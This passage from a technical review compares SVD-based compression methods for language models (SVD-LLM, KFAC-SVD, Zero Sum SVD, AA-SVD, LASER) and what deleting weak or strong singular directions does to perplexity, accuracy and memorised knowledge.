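Good curvature estimates are essential. An earlier method, GFWSVD, used the same objective but estimated the two factors from one gradient per passage. With 256 passages, the estimated Fisher matrix has a rank of at most 256, far too low for a matrix with millions of weights. Thoma and colleagues instead use the input and gradient at every token, which gives them about 524,000 samples from the same text. With 10% of the parameters of Llama 3 8B removed, perplexity was 2,570 with GFWSVD and 8.49 with KFAC-SVD, compared with 6.14 for the original model.

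With 30% removed, KFAC-SVD reached 16.23 on the same model, compared with 34.64 for SVD-LLM. Its average accuracy on six multiple-choice tests was 43.7%, compared with 37.7% for SVD-LLM and 63.3% for the original model.

### Dividing the budget between matrices

All these methods require choosing a rank for each matrix. The simplest choice is to remove the same share of parameters from each, but truncating some matrices harms the model much less than truncating others. The singular values might indicate which ones.

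Thoma and colleagues compared ways of choosing the ranks on Llama 3 8B with 40% of the parameters removed. Removing an equal share from each matrix gave a perplexity of 33.97. Choosing the ranks to minimise the total share of squared singular values lost, after whitening, gave a worse perplexity of 65.70. A given loss in one matrix may do much more harm than the same loss in another, and this difference cannot be seen in the spectrum.

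Their solution, LEMS (Layer-wise Error Modeling Search), multiplies the share lost by two corrections. For the first, they compress each matrix on its own to a tenth of its parameters and measure how much the model's predictions change. This lowered the perplexity to 27.56. The second penalises errors in early blocks, which later blocks can amplify, and lowered it to 16.08. An integer program, a standard optimisation tool for choosing among fixed options, then finds the combination of ranks with the lowest total estimated error that fits the budget.

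Abbasi and colleagues avoid choosing ranks in advance and delete one singular value at a time across the whole model. They estimate the effect of each deletion on the loss as

$$\Delta L_i \approx -\sigma_i g_i,$$

where $\sigma_i$ is a singular value of the whitened matrix and $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to it. Some estimates are negative, meaning that the deletion should improve the model. At each step, the method considers only the smallest remaining singular value of every matrix. It then deletes one that brings the running total of the estimates back towards zero, which gives Zero Sum SVD its name.

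On LLaMA-7B with 40% removed, the zero-sum rule gave a perplexity of 11.4. Of the several alternatives tested, deleting the singular value with the smallest estimated effect gave 12.0. Always deleting the smallest whitened singular value in the whole model gave 32,750, which again shows that singular values from different matrices are not comparable.

Always choosing the deletion with the most negative estimate, supposedly the most beneficial, gave 369,350. The formula assumes small changes, and its errors build up when a rule keeps selecting extreme estimates. A gradient estimate is therefore not enough to show that deleting certain directions improves a model without testing the model after the deletions.

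Zero Sum SVD keeps more directions in the MLP matrices, and fewer in the query and key matrices, than an equal split would. If compression is meant to spare the most sensitive parts of the model, the MLPs are among them. Researchers also edit the MLP matrices most often to suppress memorised text, and large cuts there are likely to have side effects.

A single low-rank approximation does not suit some matrices. Xv, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *CPSVD*, found that a few columns account for much of the error, so their method stores these columns intact and factorises the rest. In the first layer of LLaMA-7B, this cut the error by more than 90% for the attention output matrix, about a third for the down projection, and less than 10% for the other matrices. *Beyond Uniform SVD* (Xv, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes Duo-SVD, which also decides how much to compress each matrix based on how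 far disturbing it changes the model's behaviour. They report that Duo-SVD outperforms both earlier SVD methods and structured pruning.

Sometimes it is best not to factorise a matrix. *ARA* (2025) notes that allocation methods may keep a matrix whole when two factors would take more space. But the benefit of doing so cannot be measured if the search excludes the full-rank matrix. The paper also criticises methods that test each matrix separately, because the damage from reducing one matrix's rank depends on the reductions made to the others.

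### Why some layers compress better

Jaiswal and colleagues looked to training for the origin of these differences. In *From Low-Rank Gradient Subspace Stabilization to Low-Rank Weights* (2025), they report that the matrices that compress well tend to be those whose gradients settle into a few stable directions. This makes sense, because such a matrix should grow mainly along those directions.

Jaiswal and colleagues use the finding in a method called WeLore, which sets each matrix's rank from the shape of its singular value spectrum and needs no calibration data. WeLore also separates matrices with clear low-rank structure from those without it. Fine-tuning only the first group often worked about as well as fine-tuning the whole model. However, the evidence linking gradients to compressibility is a correlation across layers, and spectrum-only allocation failed in the experiment by Thoma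 and colleagues, which is a reason for caution about choosing ranks without data. Jaiswal and colleagues also did not test what the different layers had memorised. Layers with more varied gradients might store more unrelated items, or they might just perform a more complicated function.

GaLore (2024) uses low-rank gradients to save memory during training. It projects each gradient onto its strongest singular directions before the optimiser processes it, and periodically recomputes those directions. Because the directions change, the updates can add up to a full-rank matrix, so GaLore does not produce a compressed model.

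### Repairing the model

However carefully an engineer chooses the directions, truncation does some damage, and adjusting what remains can undo part of it. Safari and Hutter change only the singular values that survive. If $D$ labels the deleted values and $K$ the kept ones, the best adjustment according to their quadratic estimate of the loss is

$$\delta\sigma_K = H_{KK}^{-1}\,H_{KD}\,\sigma_D.$$

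The matrix $H_{KD}$ measures how far a change in a kept value can offset a change in a deleted one. Suppose one singular value is kept and one is deleted, the loss has curvature 1 in each, and the interaction between them is 0.5. Deleting a singular value of 2 then raises the loss by 2. Increasing the kept value by 1 reduces that rise to 1.5.

Adding this method, SVD-Surgeon, to SVD-LLM makes little difference at mild compression but a large difference at severe compression for some models. It lowered the perplexity of OPT-6.7B, an older open model, from 12.05 to 12.01 with 20% of the model removed and from 945 to 46 with 70% removed. The perplexity of LLaMA-2-7B fell from 8.38 to 8.20 at 20%, and at 70% it fell much less than OPT-6.7B's, from 253 to 233. Safari and Hutter applied the full calculated adjustment to the OPT models but only a tenth of it to LLaMA-2-7B.

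Nearly all of the gain came from the adjustment. Choosing which singular values to delete by their estimated effect on the loss, rather than by size, improved the figure for OPT-6.7B at 70% only from 47.3 to 46.4. Deleting the smallest values within each matrix is apparently a reasonable rule once whitening has changed the coordinates.

Sinha and Fleuret retrain the two thin factors of every matrix in a block together, so that the block's output matches the original as closely as possible. Before retraining, they compare several methods of choosing the factors. The methods' objectives differ in whether they use the original model's inputs, $X$, or the inputs $X'$ that a matrix receives once the earlier layers have been compressed. The table gives the WikiText-2 perplexity of LLaMA-7B.

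| Error minimised | 20% removed | 20%, retrained | 40% removed | 40%, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $W - W'$ (plain truncation) | about 20,000 | 7.35 | about 500,000 | 10.93 |
| $WX - W'X$ (as in SVD-LLM) | 7.89 | 6.89 | 13.11 | 8.35 |
| $WX' - W'X'$ | 8.22 | 7.28 | 14.87 | 8.54 |
| $WX - W'X'$ | 7.68 | 7.08 | 12.19 | 8.52 |

Without retraining, the method in the last row, which matches the original outputs from the altered inputs, works best. With retraining, the simpler SVD-LLM objective gives the lowest perplexity, and Sinha and Fleuret use it in their final method. Retraining also makes plain truncation viable, and at 20% removed, the retrained model matches the best average accuracy in the comparison.

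The model collapses after plain truncation because it depends on the deleted directions, but the remaining directions can be adjusted to replace most of their function on ordinary text. The repair fits the truncated model to the original model's outputs on 256 passages, so it might not restore abilities that those passages don't use.

Abbasi and colleagues use a lighter repair. They take one step along the gradient of the loss, truncate again, and repeat. With 60% of LLaMA-7B removed, ten rounds lowered its perplexity from 45.2 to 18.5. Many others fine-tune the compressed model with LoRA, which trains small low-rank additions to the weights. *SigmaScale* (2026) explains that recent models are harder to fine-tune because they have usually gone through several stages of training after the first, and a short repair may not reproduce the combined effect of those stages.

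Qin and colleagues also fine-tune the model before truncation, with a penalty on the "stable rank" of its whitened matrices. They define it as the square of the sum of the singular values divided by the sum of their squares. For singular values of 10, 5 and 1, this gives 2.03, compared with 1.26 under the more common definition.

Qin and colleagues found that tuning on a small sample can make a model worse on other text. At 20% removed, preparation with 256 WikiText-2 passages improved perplexity on WikiText-2 from 7.94 to 7.03 but worsened it on C4 from 15.84 to 36.64, which they attribute to overfitting. When prepared and unprepared models both had LoRA fine-tuning on 50,000 examples from a separate instruction dataset, the prepared model did better on both WikiText-2 and C4.

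### Current results

The next table compares recent methods on LLaMA-7B. The original model has a perplexity of 5.68 on WikiText-2 and 7.34 on C4, and an average accuracy of 55% on seven multiple-choice tests of common sense and basic reasoning. The CPSVD results come from its own paper, which averages accuracy over six tests instead of seven, so the table leaves out its accuracy. Qin and colleagues do not report accuracy for this model.

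| Method | WikiText-2, 20% removed | C4, 20% | Accuracy, 20% | WikiText-2, 40% removed | C4, 40% | Accuracy, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVD-LLM | 7.94 | 15.84 | 44% | 13.11 | 49.83 | 37% |
| CPSVD | 7.20 | 11.90 | – | 10.85 | 25.93 | – |
| Zero Sum SVD | 6.74 | 10.74 | 50% | 11.44 | 34.13 | 41% |
| Zero Sum SVD, five repairs | 6.43 | 10.42 | 51% | 9.45 | 26.20 | 42% |
| AA-SVD | 6.89 | 12.04 | 50% | 8.35 | 18.97 | 44% |
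| Low-Rank Prehab with LoRA | 7.24 | 10.99 | – | 9.15 | 13.67 | – |

Small differences between papers mean little, because SVD-LLM's WikiText-2 perplexity at 60% removal is 53.7, 66.6 or 72.9 depending on the paper. The methods at the bottom of the table also involve more training than those at the top. Fine-tuning accounts for most of the last row's advantage, since SVD-LLM with the same fine-tuning but no preparation reaches perplexities of 9.27 on WikiText-2 and 15.63 on C4 at 40% removal.

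The accuracy figures overstate the models' ability because the tests are multiple-choice, and guessing alone would average about 31%. The original model scores only 24 points above that. When 20% of the model is removed, AA-SVD loses about a fifth of this margin. When 40% is removed, AA-SVD loses nearly half of it and SVD-LLM loses three quarters.

Some published figures for plain truncation cannot be right. *CPSVD* reports 2% accuracy for LLaMA-7B on PIQA, but each PIQA question has two possible answers, so even a completely broken model should get about half right. Sinha and Fleuret's average of 31% for plain truncation is what we would expect from guessing.

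Newer models seem harder to compress. Removing 40% of the parameters with AA-SVD raised LLaMA-2-7B's perplexity by 56%, from 5.47 to 8.55, but more than doubled Llama 3 8B's, from 6.24 to 13.66. Llama 3 may make fuller use of its weights because Meta trained it on several times as much text as Llama 2, though Sinha and Fleuret did not test this explanation.

Mild compression can still have little effect on performance. At 10% compression, Thoma and colleagues' combination of KFAC-SVD and LEMS gave Llama 3 8B a perplexity of 6.51 and an accuracy of 61.8%, compared with 6.14 and 63.3% for the original. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose slightly, from 62.0% to 62.6%. At 30% compression, accuracy fell to 49.9% for Llama 3 8B and 53.3% for Qwen3-8B.

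### Structured pruning and lower precision

Structured pruning, which removes whole neurons, attention heads or layers, is the closest alternative to low-rank factorisation because it also leaves a smaller model that ordinary hardware can run. The table shows the average accuracy of LLaMA-2-7B on five multiple-choice tests with 40% of the parameters removed. The original model scores 65%, and guessing would score about 35%.

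| Method | Type | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Bonsai | structured pruning | 53% |
| AA-SVD | low-rank | 52% |
| SliceGPT | structured pruning | 51% |
| Wanda-sp | structured pruning | 50% |
| LLM-Pruner | structured pruning | 48% |
| Zero Sum SVD | low-rank | 45% |
| SVD-LLM | low-rank | 40–41% |

At this size, low-rank factorisation has no clear advantage in accuracy. It does better with milder compression. Abbasi and colleagues removed 20% of LLaMA-13B and measured 68% accuracy for Zero Sum SVD and 66% for FLAP, the better of two pruning methods. The original model scored 70%.

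Low-rank factorisation looks better when measured by perplexity. For LLaMA-7B compressed to fit into 7 gigabytes of memory, Sinha and Fleuret report a perplexity of 8.35 with AA-SVD and between 21.7 and 43.1 with three pruning methods. But they measure this on WikiText-2, which also supplies AA-SVD's calibration data, so the comparison may favour their method.

Papers on low-rank compression often report much better results using a storage format from *Dobi-SVD*, which keeps part of the factors at 8 bits per number instead of 16. With it, AA-SVD scores 60% in the comparison above and Zero Sum SVD 57%, both ahead of all the pruning methods. The format removes the storage threshold, so a 20% reduction in size requires deleting only 20% of the directions.

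Much of that gain comes from the lower precision. Abbasi and colleagues reduced the size of LLaMA-7B by 60% in two ways. Truncation alone gave a perplexity of 45.17. Truncating by only 20% and then storing the remaining numbers at 8 bits instead of 16 gave 6.73, almost the same as the 6.74 from the 20% truncation alone. Halving the bits per number therefore did far less damage than removing most of the directions.

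### What average scores can miss

None of these benchmarks tests verbatim recall. In multiple-choice tests, a model ranks a few given answers, which it can do without reproducing any sentence from its training data. *SVD-LLM V2* (2025) includes two tests in which the model has to write its answer, one of them on school mathematics, but these do not measure verbatim recall either. Safari and Hutter measured only perplexity, which they list as a limitation.

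Perplexity is too coarse to detect the loss of memorised passages. Suppose one token in a thousand belongs to a passage the model can recite, and compression lowers the probability of each such token from nearly 1 to 0.05. The model can then no longer recite any of these passages, but its average loss rises by only 0.003 and its perplexity by 0.3%, from 5.68 to 5.70. Even the best result at 20% removed in the table for LLaMA-7B shows a rise more than forty times as large.

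A rise in perplexity is also ambiguous. Meta trained LLaMA on data that included Wikipedia and C4, the sources of the two main test texts. A compressed model may predict these texts less well because it has lost general language ability or because it has lost memorised text. Fine-tuning to repair the model complicates this further, since it can suppress memorised passages or teach the model new ones. To attribute a loss of recall to the deleted directions, an experimenter would have to test the model after truncation but before any fine-tuning.

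## Deleting singular directions from pretrained models and testing their answers

Sharma and colleagues tested truncated language models without fine-tuning them first. They asked the models factual questions rather than checking for recited passages. In some cases, deleting most of a single weight matrix made the answers much better. This early result dates from December 2023, and they published it at the ICLR conference in 2024. Other researchers have since repeated the experiment on newer models and proposed explanations, and one group has found that weak directions can matter a great deal.

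### One matrix at a time

The method, called LASER (layer-selective rank reduction), truncates one matrix and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Each edit has three settings: the type of matrix, the layer, and the fraction of the full rank to keep. For each task, Sharma and colleagues try many combinations of these settings on 20% of the questions, pick the most accurate, and report its accuracy on the other 80%.

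The first tests used GPT-J, an open model from 2021 with 6 billion parameters, because its training data, the Pile, is public. Removing most of the directions from its attention matrices had little effect on the answers. In the MLP matrices, truncation made the answers worse in the early layers and began to improve them at around layer 20 of 28. The later searches therefore covered only the MLP matrices. Each layer has two of these, with seven or eight fractions to try for each, so GPT-J has over 400 candidate edits if all eight are tried.

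The best edits were severe. For CounterFact, a test of factual knowledge, the search selected the up projection in GPT-J's last layer and kept 1% of its rank, or 40 of 4,096 directions. (A caption in the paper gives the remaining rank as 4, which would be 0.1%.) This is far below the matrix's effective rank, so LASER deletes intermediate and many fairly strong directions as well as weak ones. The "higher-order components" it removes can include 99% of the matrix's directions.

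The table shows accuracy before and after the best edit for each model and task.

| Test | Possible answers | RoBERTa | GPT-J | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact (facts) | open | 17.3 → 19.3% | 13.1 → 24.0% | 35.6 → 37.6% |
| WikidataQA (facts) | open | 28.0 → 30.7% | 51.8 → 65.9% | 59.5 → 62.0% |
| HotPotQA (longer answers) | open | 6.1 → 6.7% | 19.6 → 19.5% | 16.5 → 17.2% |
| Gender from a biography | 2 | 87.5 → 93.7% | 70.9 → 97.5% | 75.5 → 88.4% |
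| Profession from a biography | 8 | 64.5 → 72.5% | 75.6 → 82.1% | 85.0 → 86.7% |
| FEVER (true or false claims) | 2 | 50.0 → 52.3% | 50.2 → 56.2% | 59.3 → 64.5% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 2 | 56.2 → 56.2% | 54.9 → 55.6% | 50.5 → 56.2% |
| Epistemic Reasoning (who knows what) | 2 | 37.1 → 41.8% | 37.1 → 38.3% | 44.8 → 63.4% |

GPT-J's accuracy on CounterFact nearly doubled, but the other two models gained only 2 percentage points each, and accuracy on HotPotQA barely changed for any of them. Truncating several of GPT-J's MLP matrices by different amounts raised its CounterFact accuracy further, to 29.2%. GPT-J also became more consistent across paraphrases. Of the facts it already answered correctly, the share it got right in every paraphrase rose by about 25 percentage points.

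The edit slightly reduced GPT-J's fluency. Its perplexity on the Pile rose from 4.8 to 5.0 when Sharma and colleagues truncated an up projection, and to 4.9 when they truncated a down projection. The 4% rise from the up projection is modest given that the matrix lost nearly all its directions, but it came from editing just one of the model's 56 MLP matrices.

Two checks in the appendix suggest that the gain does not depend entirely on singular directions. Setting the smallest individual weights of the late MLP matrices to zero improved CounterFact accuracy by a similar amount. This may be much the same edit, since Yunis and colleagues found that such pruning largely preserves the strongest singular directions. Removing a layer completely could also work better than leaving it intact, though not as well as keeping a few of its directions. Part of the benefit therefore seems to come from suppressing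 a late MLP layer's output, regardless of what its weak directions contain.

### What the search selects for

LASER can be criticised for searching for a new edit for every task. It tests the chosen edits on separate questions, so lucky choices don't inflate the reported scores. But the results show only that truncating some matrix helps on most of these tasks, not that weak directions are harmful in general.

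The best edits also differ greatly between tasks. For GPT-J, the search picked layer 14 for questions about gender and layer 18 for questions about profession, although both sets use biographies from the same collection. For TruthfulQA, it picked layer 7 and kept 80% of the rank. Sharma and colleagues do not report how an edit chosen for one task affects accuracy on the others, so a user with a mix of questions cannot tell whether any single edit would help.

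Because the edits are chosen for accuracy, some gains on two-answer tests may come from a change in the model's default answer and involve no recovered knowledge. RoBERTa and GPT-J are very different models, yet both start at exactly 37.1% on Epistemic Reasoning, as they would if both always gave the same answer and it was correct 37.1% of the time. Always giving the other answer would score 62.9%, close to Llama 2's 63.4% after its edit. On TruthfulQA, RoBERTa scores 56.2% with and without truncation, and Llama 2 rises from 50.5% to the same 56.2%. Sharma and colleagues do not report how often each answer is correct, so this explanation is only an inference.

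GPT-J could not plausibly have reached 97.5% accuracy on gender by always giving the same answer. Truncation raised its accuracy by 27 points but worsened its average loss from 3.86 to 4.20, which means the typical probability of the correct word fell from 2.1% to 1.5%. Accuracy could still rise because it depends only on whether "male" or "female" has the higher probability.

CounterFact and WikidataQA require the model to produce a name or word itself, so the gains on these tests cannot come from defaulting to yes or no. These gains are the best evidence that truncation can bring out knowledge the full model fails to express.

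### Rare facts and the weak directions on their own

Sharma and colleagues checked how common the recovered facts were in GPT-J's training data, the Pile, by searching it for passages that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. Most of the recovered facts were rare, and the gains were largest for the rarest. The size of this effect is uncertain, because their chart appears to divide the number of corrected answers by the number that were already correct. GPT-J probably answered fewer questions about rare facts correctly before the deletion, which would make the ratio for those facts larger.

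Deleting weak directions from GPT-J made rarely seen facts easier to recall. If the model had stored everything it memorised in those directions, these facts should have become harder to recall, so the result is evidence against that idea. However, later experiments with edits that suppress recitation suggest the opposite for rare facts.

Sharma and colleagues then did the reverse of LASER by deleting the strong directions and keeping only the weak ones. They tested GPT-J on the questions whose answers LASER had corrected. One example in the published version asks for the native language of Paul Citroen, which is Dutch. GPT-J answers "the" with the whole matrix, "Dutch" with only the strong directions, and "French" with only the weak ones. For other questions, the weak directions alone produce a common word such as "the" or "of".

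Sharma and colleagues suggest that the matrix holds conflicting answers, which combine into a generic one. Suppose the strong directions add 3 to the score of "Dutch", 2 to "the" and nothing to "French", while the weak directions add 3 to "French", 2 to "the" and nothing to "Dutch". Each half alone gives a language the highest score, but when they are added together, "the" scores 4 and each language scores 3. In a real MLP, the two halves do not simply add up, because a nonlinear function follows the up projection.

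The account is a hypothesis, and Sharma and colleagues describe part of the evidence for it as anecdotal. They also looked only at questions that truncation had corrected, where the deleted directions must have been pushing the model away from the right answer. The test does not show what the same directions contribute to questions that the full model gets right, or to ordinary text, where the rise in perplexity after deletion suggests they are useful.

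### Generic words in the feed-forward layers

Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, offer a simpler explanation. They argue that MLP layers learn which words commonly follow the latest word, such as "the" after "in", while attention learns to find the answer from the rest of the prompt. Truncating a late MLP layer would then weaken these associations and make the more specific answer more likely.

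Their clearest example uses Pythia 1B and the prompt "Madrid is located in".

| Next word | Full model | After LASER |
|---|---|---|
| "the" | 49.9% | 2.7% |
| "Spain" | 7.9% | 30.0% |
| "a" | 6.9% | 0.2% |

The full model could already name the right country, since it continued the sentence with "the north of Spain" (Madrid is in the centre). Chen and colleagues note that a better prompt, "Madrid is located in the country of", produces "Spain" without any truncation. CounterFact requires GPT-J to give the answer as its next token, so some of the 11-point gain may come from questions that the full model would have answered correctly a few words later.

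To study the mechanism, Chen and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on an artificial task. In each sequence of 256 characters, a trigger character is followed about half the time by that sequence's own correct answer and otherwise by a generic token, which is the same in every sequence. Each sequence ends with the trigger, and the model must predict what comes next. The trained model predicted the generic token about half the time. When Chen and colleagues removed its second MLP, the model predicted the correct answer with a probability of about 98%. The generic association was in the MLP, and attention had learned to focus only on the correct answers.

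They also proved, for a simplified model, why training leads the MLP to predict the generic token. The MLP receives the trigger itself, so every example in which the generic token follows pushes its weights in the same direction. Attention begins by averaging over the whole sequence, most of which is irrelevant, and its first update favours the generic token less by a factor of about $N$, the number of possible answers. The MLP therefore learns to predict the generic token first. Similarly, Pythia 1B gave "the" a high probability after only about 10 training steps, and the correct answers emerged much later.

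These results explain why silencing a late MLP can help, but they do not show that generic words lie in its weak directions. Chen and colleagues addressed that question with another model, which has no MLP and must store both kinds of association in one matrix. They proved that, with two possible answers, the weaker of the matrix's two singular directions holds the generic token, so truncation removes it.

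That ordering may hold only in very small cases. If all the embeddings are at right angles and the weights start at zero, we can calculate the relative strengths after long training for any number of answers $N$. The directions that distinguish the answers have strength $(N+1)/(N-1)$, and the direction that favours the generic token has strength $\sqrt{N+1}$. With two answers these are 3 and 1.7, which agrees with the theorem. With ten answers they are 1.2 and 3.3, so truncation would delete the answers and keep the generic token. The growth argument also predicts this, because every example supports the generic association. We still have no explanation for why GPT-J's weak directions favour common words.

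### Newer models and faster searches

Chen and colleagues also tried LASER on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using models from 2024 and varying the number of worked examples in the prompt. Phi-3 and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had already been fine-tuned to follow instructions, while the base Llama 3.1 8B had not.

| Worked examples | Phi-3 | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
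| 1 | 56.0 → 66.1% | 44.7 → 46.1% | 72.6 → 73.6% |
| 2 | 72.2 → 74.4% | 50.0 → 50.7% | 74.7 → 75.6% |
| 4 | 78.2 → 77.0% | 57.6 → 55.9% | 78.5 → 77.7% |
| 8 | 82.7 → 82.3% | 56.0 → 53.8% | 79.7 → 77.0% |

Truncation helped all three models when the prompt had one or two worked examples and hurt them when it had four or eight. One explanation is that the effects of LASER and worked examples partly overlap, because both move the model away from its default answers and towards the kind the test requires. Once the prompt does this well enough, truncation would then only do damage. For Phi-3, a second worked example improved accuracy by 16 points, compared with 10 for LASER.

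Sreeram, Maalouf and colleagues (2025) reach a similar view in *Compress to Impress*. The researchers, who include Sharma, call the original search impractical because it needs a pass through a large dataset for every candidate matrix. They find that 100 examples are enough both to choose the matrix and to check the result. They argue that this is because adapting to a task depends mainly on the style of its prompts, which a few examples reveal, and much less on the amount of data. If so, LASER mostly adjusts how a model responds to a format.

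To decide which matrices to truncate, Sreeram and colleagues compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each singular value:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \sigma_i} = u_i^{\top} G\, v_i.$$

Here $G$ is the ordinary gradient for the whole matrix, so a single backward pass gives the scores for every direction. The method adds up the negative gradients among each matrix's last twenty singular values and truncates the matrices with the most negative sums. It also cuts each matrix into blocks of rows and truncates each block separately, since different groups of rows may need different directions. The full method raised accuracy by up to 24.6 points and ran up to 52 times as fast as the original search.

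The selection rule is puzzling because Sreeram and colleagues treat a large negative gradient as a reason to delete a direction, but by their own formula it means that strengthening the direction would lower the loss. This may be only a mistake in the description, but if the code follows the text, the method favours pruning matrices whose weak directions could help with the task, and it must rely heavily on the final accuracy check.

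The most recent version needs no gradients. *Efficient LLM Adaptation with Forward-Only Passes* (Huang, Balashankar and Aminifar, 2026) scores each weak singular direction by what it adds to the matrix's output as the model processes a text. The score is the average cosine between the direction's contributions at different tokens. These contributions are all positive or negative multiples of one fixed vector, so the score depends only on how consistent their sign is. A direction that is positive at 90% of the tokens scores about 0.64, and one that is positive at half of them scores about zero. The method counts a direction that scores lower than the matrix's full output as a reason to truncate that matrix.

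On GPT-J, this method improved accuracy by an average of 11.3 points over the eight tests, compared with 10.1 for the gradient method and 8.2 for LASER, and its search was about 37 times as fast as LASER's. However, its accuracy advantage over LASER comes entirely from Epistemic Reasoning, where it raised GPT-J from 37.1% to 62.8%. A model that switched from always giving one answer to always giving the other would show almost exactly the same change. The gradient method reached 62.3% on that test. On the other seven tests, the new method and LASER both gained 9.2 points on average, and the gradient method gained 8.0.

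Huang and colleagues also report that their method works on models with up to 57 billion parameters, including versions of Mistral, Qwen2, DeepSeek and the more recent Gemma 4, so the effect is not confined to GPT-J. However, these methods choose an edit for each task by measuring accuracy on examples of that task.

The preference for late layers may not be universal. *Low-Rank Tensor Approximation of Weights in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an extension called Tensor LASER, which truncates the middle layers most and keeps more of the early and late ones. But Tensor LASER is designed to compress the model without losing accuracy, so it may favour different layers from a method designed to improve accuracy.

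### Deleting one tenth of the spectrum at a time

LASER searches for deletions that improve a model's performance. In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats and colleagues instead deleted each part of the spectrum in turn and measured how much worse the model performed. They studied BERT, Pythia 410M and Llama 3.1 8B, and first checked which singular directions of each matrix match the directions in which its inputs vary.

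For this they ran text through the model and computed the covariance matrix of the vectors entering each weight matrix. The eigenvectors $f_j$ of this covariance matrix are the natural axes of the inputs. For each input direction $v_k$ of the weight matrix, they found the best match among them:

$$O_k = \max_j |v_k^{\top} f_j|.$$

A value of 1 means that the singular direction lies along one of the axes. In BERT, whose vectors have 768 entries, a random direction would score about 0.12. The strongest and weakest directions of an up projection in BERT scored above 0.5, while those in between, inside the Marchenko-Pastur bulk, scored much lower. Pythia's up and down projections and Llama's gate and up projections showed the same pattern. Llama's down projection and the attention output matrices of both models showed little or no overlap at the weak end.

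In Pythia, the strong directions began to match the inputs within the first 1,000 training steps, but the weak directions of the MLP matrices did so only late in pretraining.

A high overlap shows that training has shaped a direction, but not that the model relies on it. The measure takes the best match among all the axes, including those along which the inputs hardly vary. A weak singular direction that matches such an axis would contribute almost nothing to the output.

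Staats and colleagues sorted the singular values of each matrix by size and divided them into ten equal groups. They deleted one group from every matrix of a given type, such as all of Pythia's up projections, and measured the rise in perplexity on a collection of books. Deleting the largest tenth raised perplexity most in every type of matrix. In the query, key and value matrices, the increase shrank as the deleted values got smaller. In the up and down projections, however, deleting the smallest tenth raised perplexity more than deleting groups from the middle.

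This comparison is a stronger test than deleting the top or bottom half of the spectrum. Deleting the weakest tenth always changes the weights least, so the extra damage cannot come from a larger edit. The result also contradicts the simplest version of the noise model, in which the weakest directions hold no information and the first deletions do no harm.

Staats and colleagues suggest that the shape of the matrix explains why the weakest directions can hold information. In a random square matrix, many singular values are already close to zero. Pythia's MLP matrices are four times as long in one dimension as in the other, and the singular values of a random matrix of that shape run from about 0.5 to 1.5 in units of the noise level. None of these values starts near zero, so training can weaken particular features of the input by shrinking their singular values. Setting such a singular value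 to zero then removes a weakened signal that the model still used.

Directions that training has hardly changed can matter too. In an appendix, Staats and colleagues trained two image classifiers, one with its first two layers frozen at their random initial values. The ordinary network reached 53.5% accuracy and the frozen one 46%. When they deleted singular values from those two layers until 80% of the total was gone, the ordinary network stayed at about 50%, but the frozen one fell to random guessing. Although the frozen layers contained nothing learned, the later layers had learned to depend on details of their random output. A rise in error after a deletion therefore doesn't prove that the deleted directions stored knowledge, memorised or otherwise.

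LASER truncates one late matrix, usually removing the middle of the spectrum along with the weak end, and is tuned for accuracy on a single task, whereas the decile experiment edits every block at once and measures how well the model predicts ordinary text. Weak directions could easily be useful for text in general while one late matrix interferes with short factual answers.

### Deleting before or after fine-tuning

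Staats and colleagues propose a different way to reconcile the evidence, arguing that weak directions matter mainly after fine-tuning. They point out that Sharma and colleagues, who found that deleting weak directions could help, did no fine-tuning. The paper that introduced FWSVD, the Fisher-weighted form of truncation, found that weak directions could be important, but its researchers fine-tuned their models for a task before compressing them.

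Their evidence comes from BERT and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. They deleted a tenth of the singular values from every matrix except the embeddings, either before or after fine-tuning the model on BoolQ. Deleting the largest tenth did serious damage in both cases. Deleting the smallest tenth before fine-tuning made no difference beyond the variation between five runs, but deleting it after fine-tuning reduced accuracy sharply.

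In the version where deletion comes first, fine-tuning can repair the damage. It can even rebuild the deleted directions, because the edited matrices keep their full shape and nothing holds those singular values at zero. In the other version, the model has no chance to recover. This difference matters because retraining can largely repair a model after plain truncation, as Sinha and Fleuret found. A fairer comparison would train both versions briefly after the deletion.

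Other results count against fine-tuning as the main explanation. Plain truncation ruins the original LLaMA-7B, which was not fine-tuned for any task. In the decile experiment, Pythia had important weak directions straight after pretraining. In the GSM8K tests, LASER had much the same effect on the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B as on the base version, with small gains for short prompts and losses of 2 to 3 points for prompts with eight examples. The difference between LASER and FWSVD may be due more to scale and selection, since LASER edits one matrix that a search has shown to be safe to edit, while compression has to truncate matrices throughout the model.

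Developers use fine-tuning to align models, for example by training them to refuse harmful requests. Staats and colleagues warn that if fine-tuning works mainly through weak directions, truncating an aligned model could undo its alignment. They suggest that this might also explain some of LASER's gains, because alignment can make a model worse at certain tasks. This explanation cannot apply to GPT-J, which had no alignment training.

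The warning is plausible, but the experiments do not test it. They used BERT, a small model from 2018, and answering questions about a passage is very different from refusing a request. A proper test would truncate an aligned chat model and measure both its refusals and its general ability, since a broken model may fail to refuse because it no longer understands the request.

Staats and colleagues first posted the paper in October 2024, revised it in February 2025, and later presented a version at the NeurIPS conference. In the abstract of that version, they claim more cautiously that after fine-tuning the smallest tenth "can be the third most influential part of the spectrum". They also add a linear random-matrix model of how weak directions can carry more information than stronger ones. The abstract no longer mentions alignment.

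The effect may also depend on how long fine-tuning lasts. *Task Dependent Importance of Small Singular Values During Fine-Tuning*, a small project on a compact version of BERT, reports that the weakest directions are critical early in fine-tuning and become less important with more training. Comparing models only before and after fine-tuning would not show this change.

*Shortcuts in the Tail* (2026) truncates the weight changes made by fine-tuning to stop a model from relying on shortcuts, superficial cues that predict the right answer in the training data. The method subtracts the original weights from the fine-tuned ones, decomposes the difference, and keeps only its strongest directions. In tests on three instruction-tuned models with between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters and four classification tasks, truncation narrowed the accuracy gap caused by shortcuts in every case, by up to a factor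 of five on one task, and lowered overall accuracy by less than 2 points.

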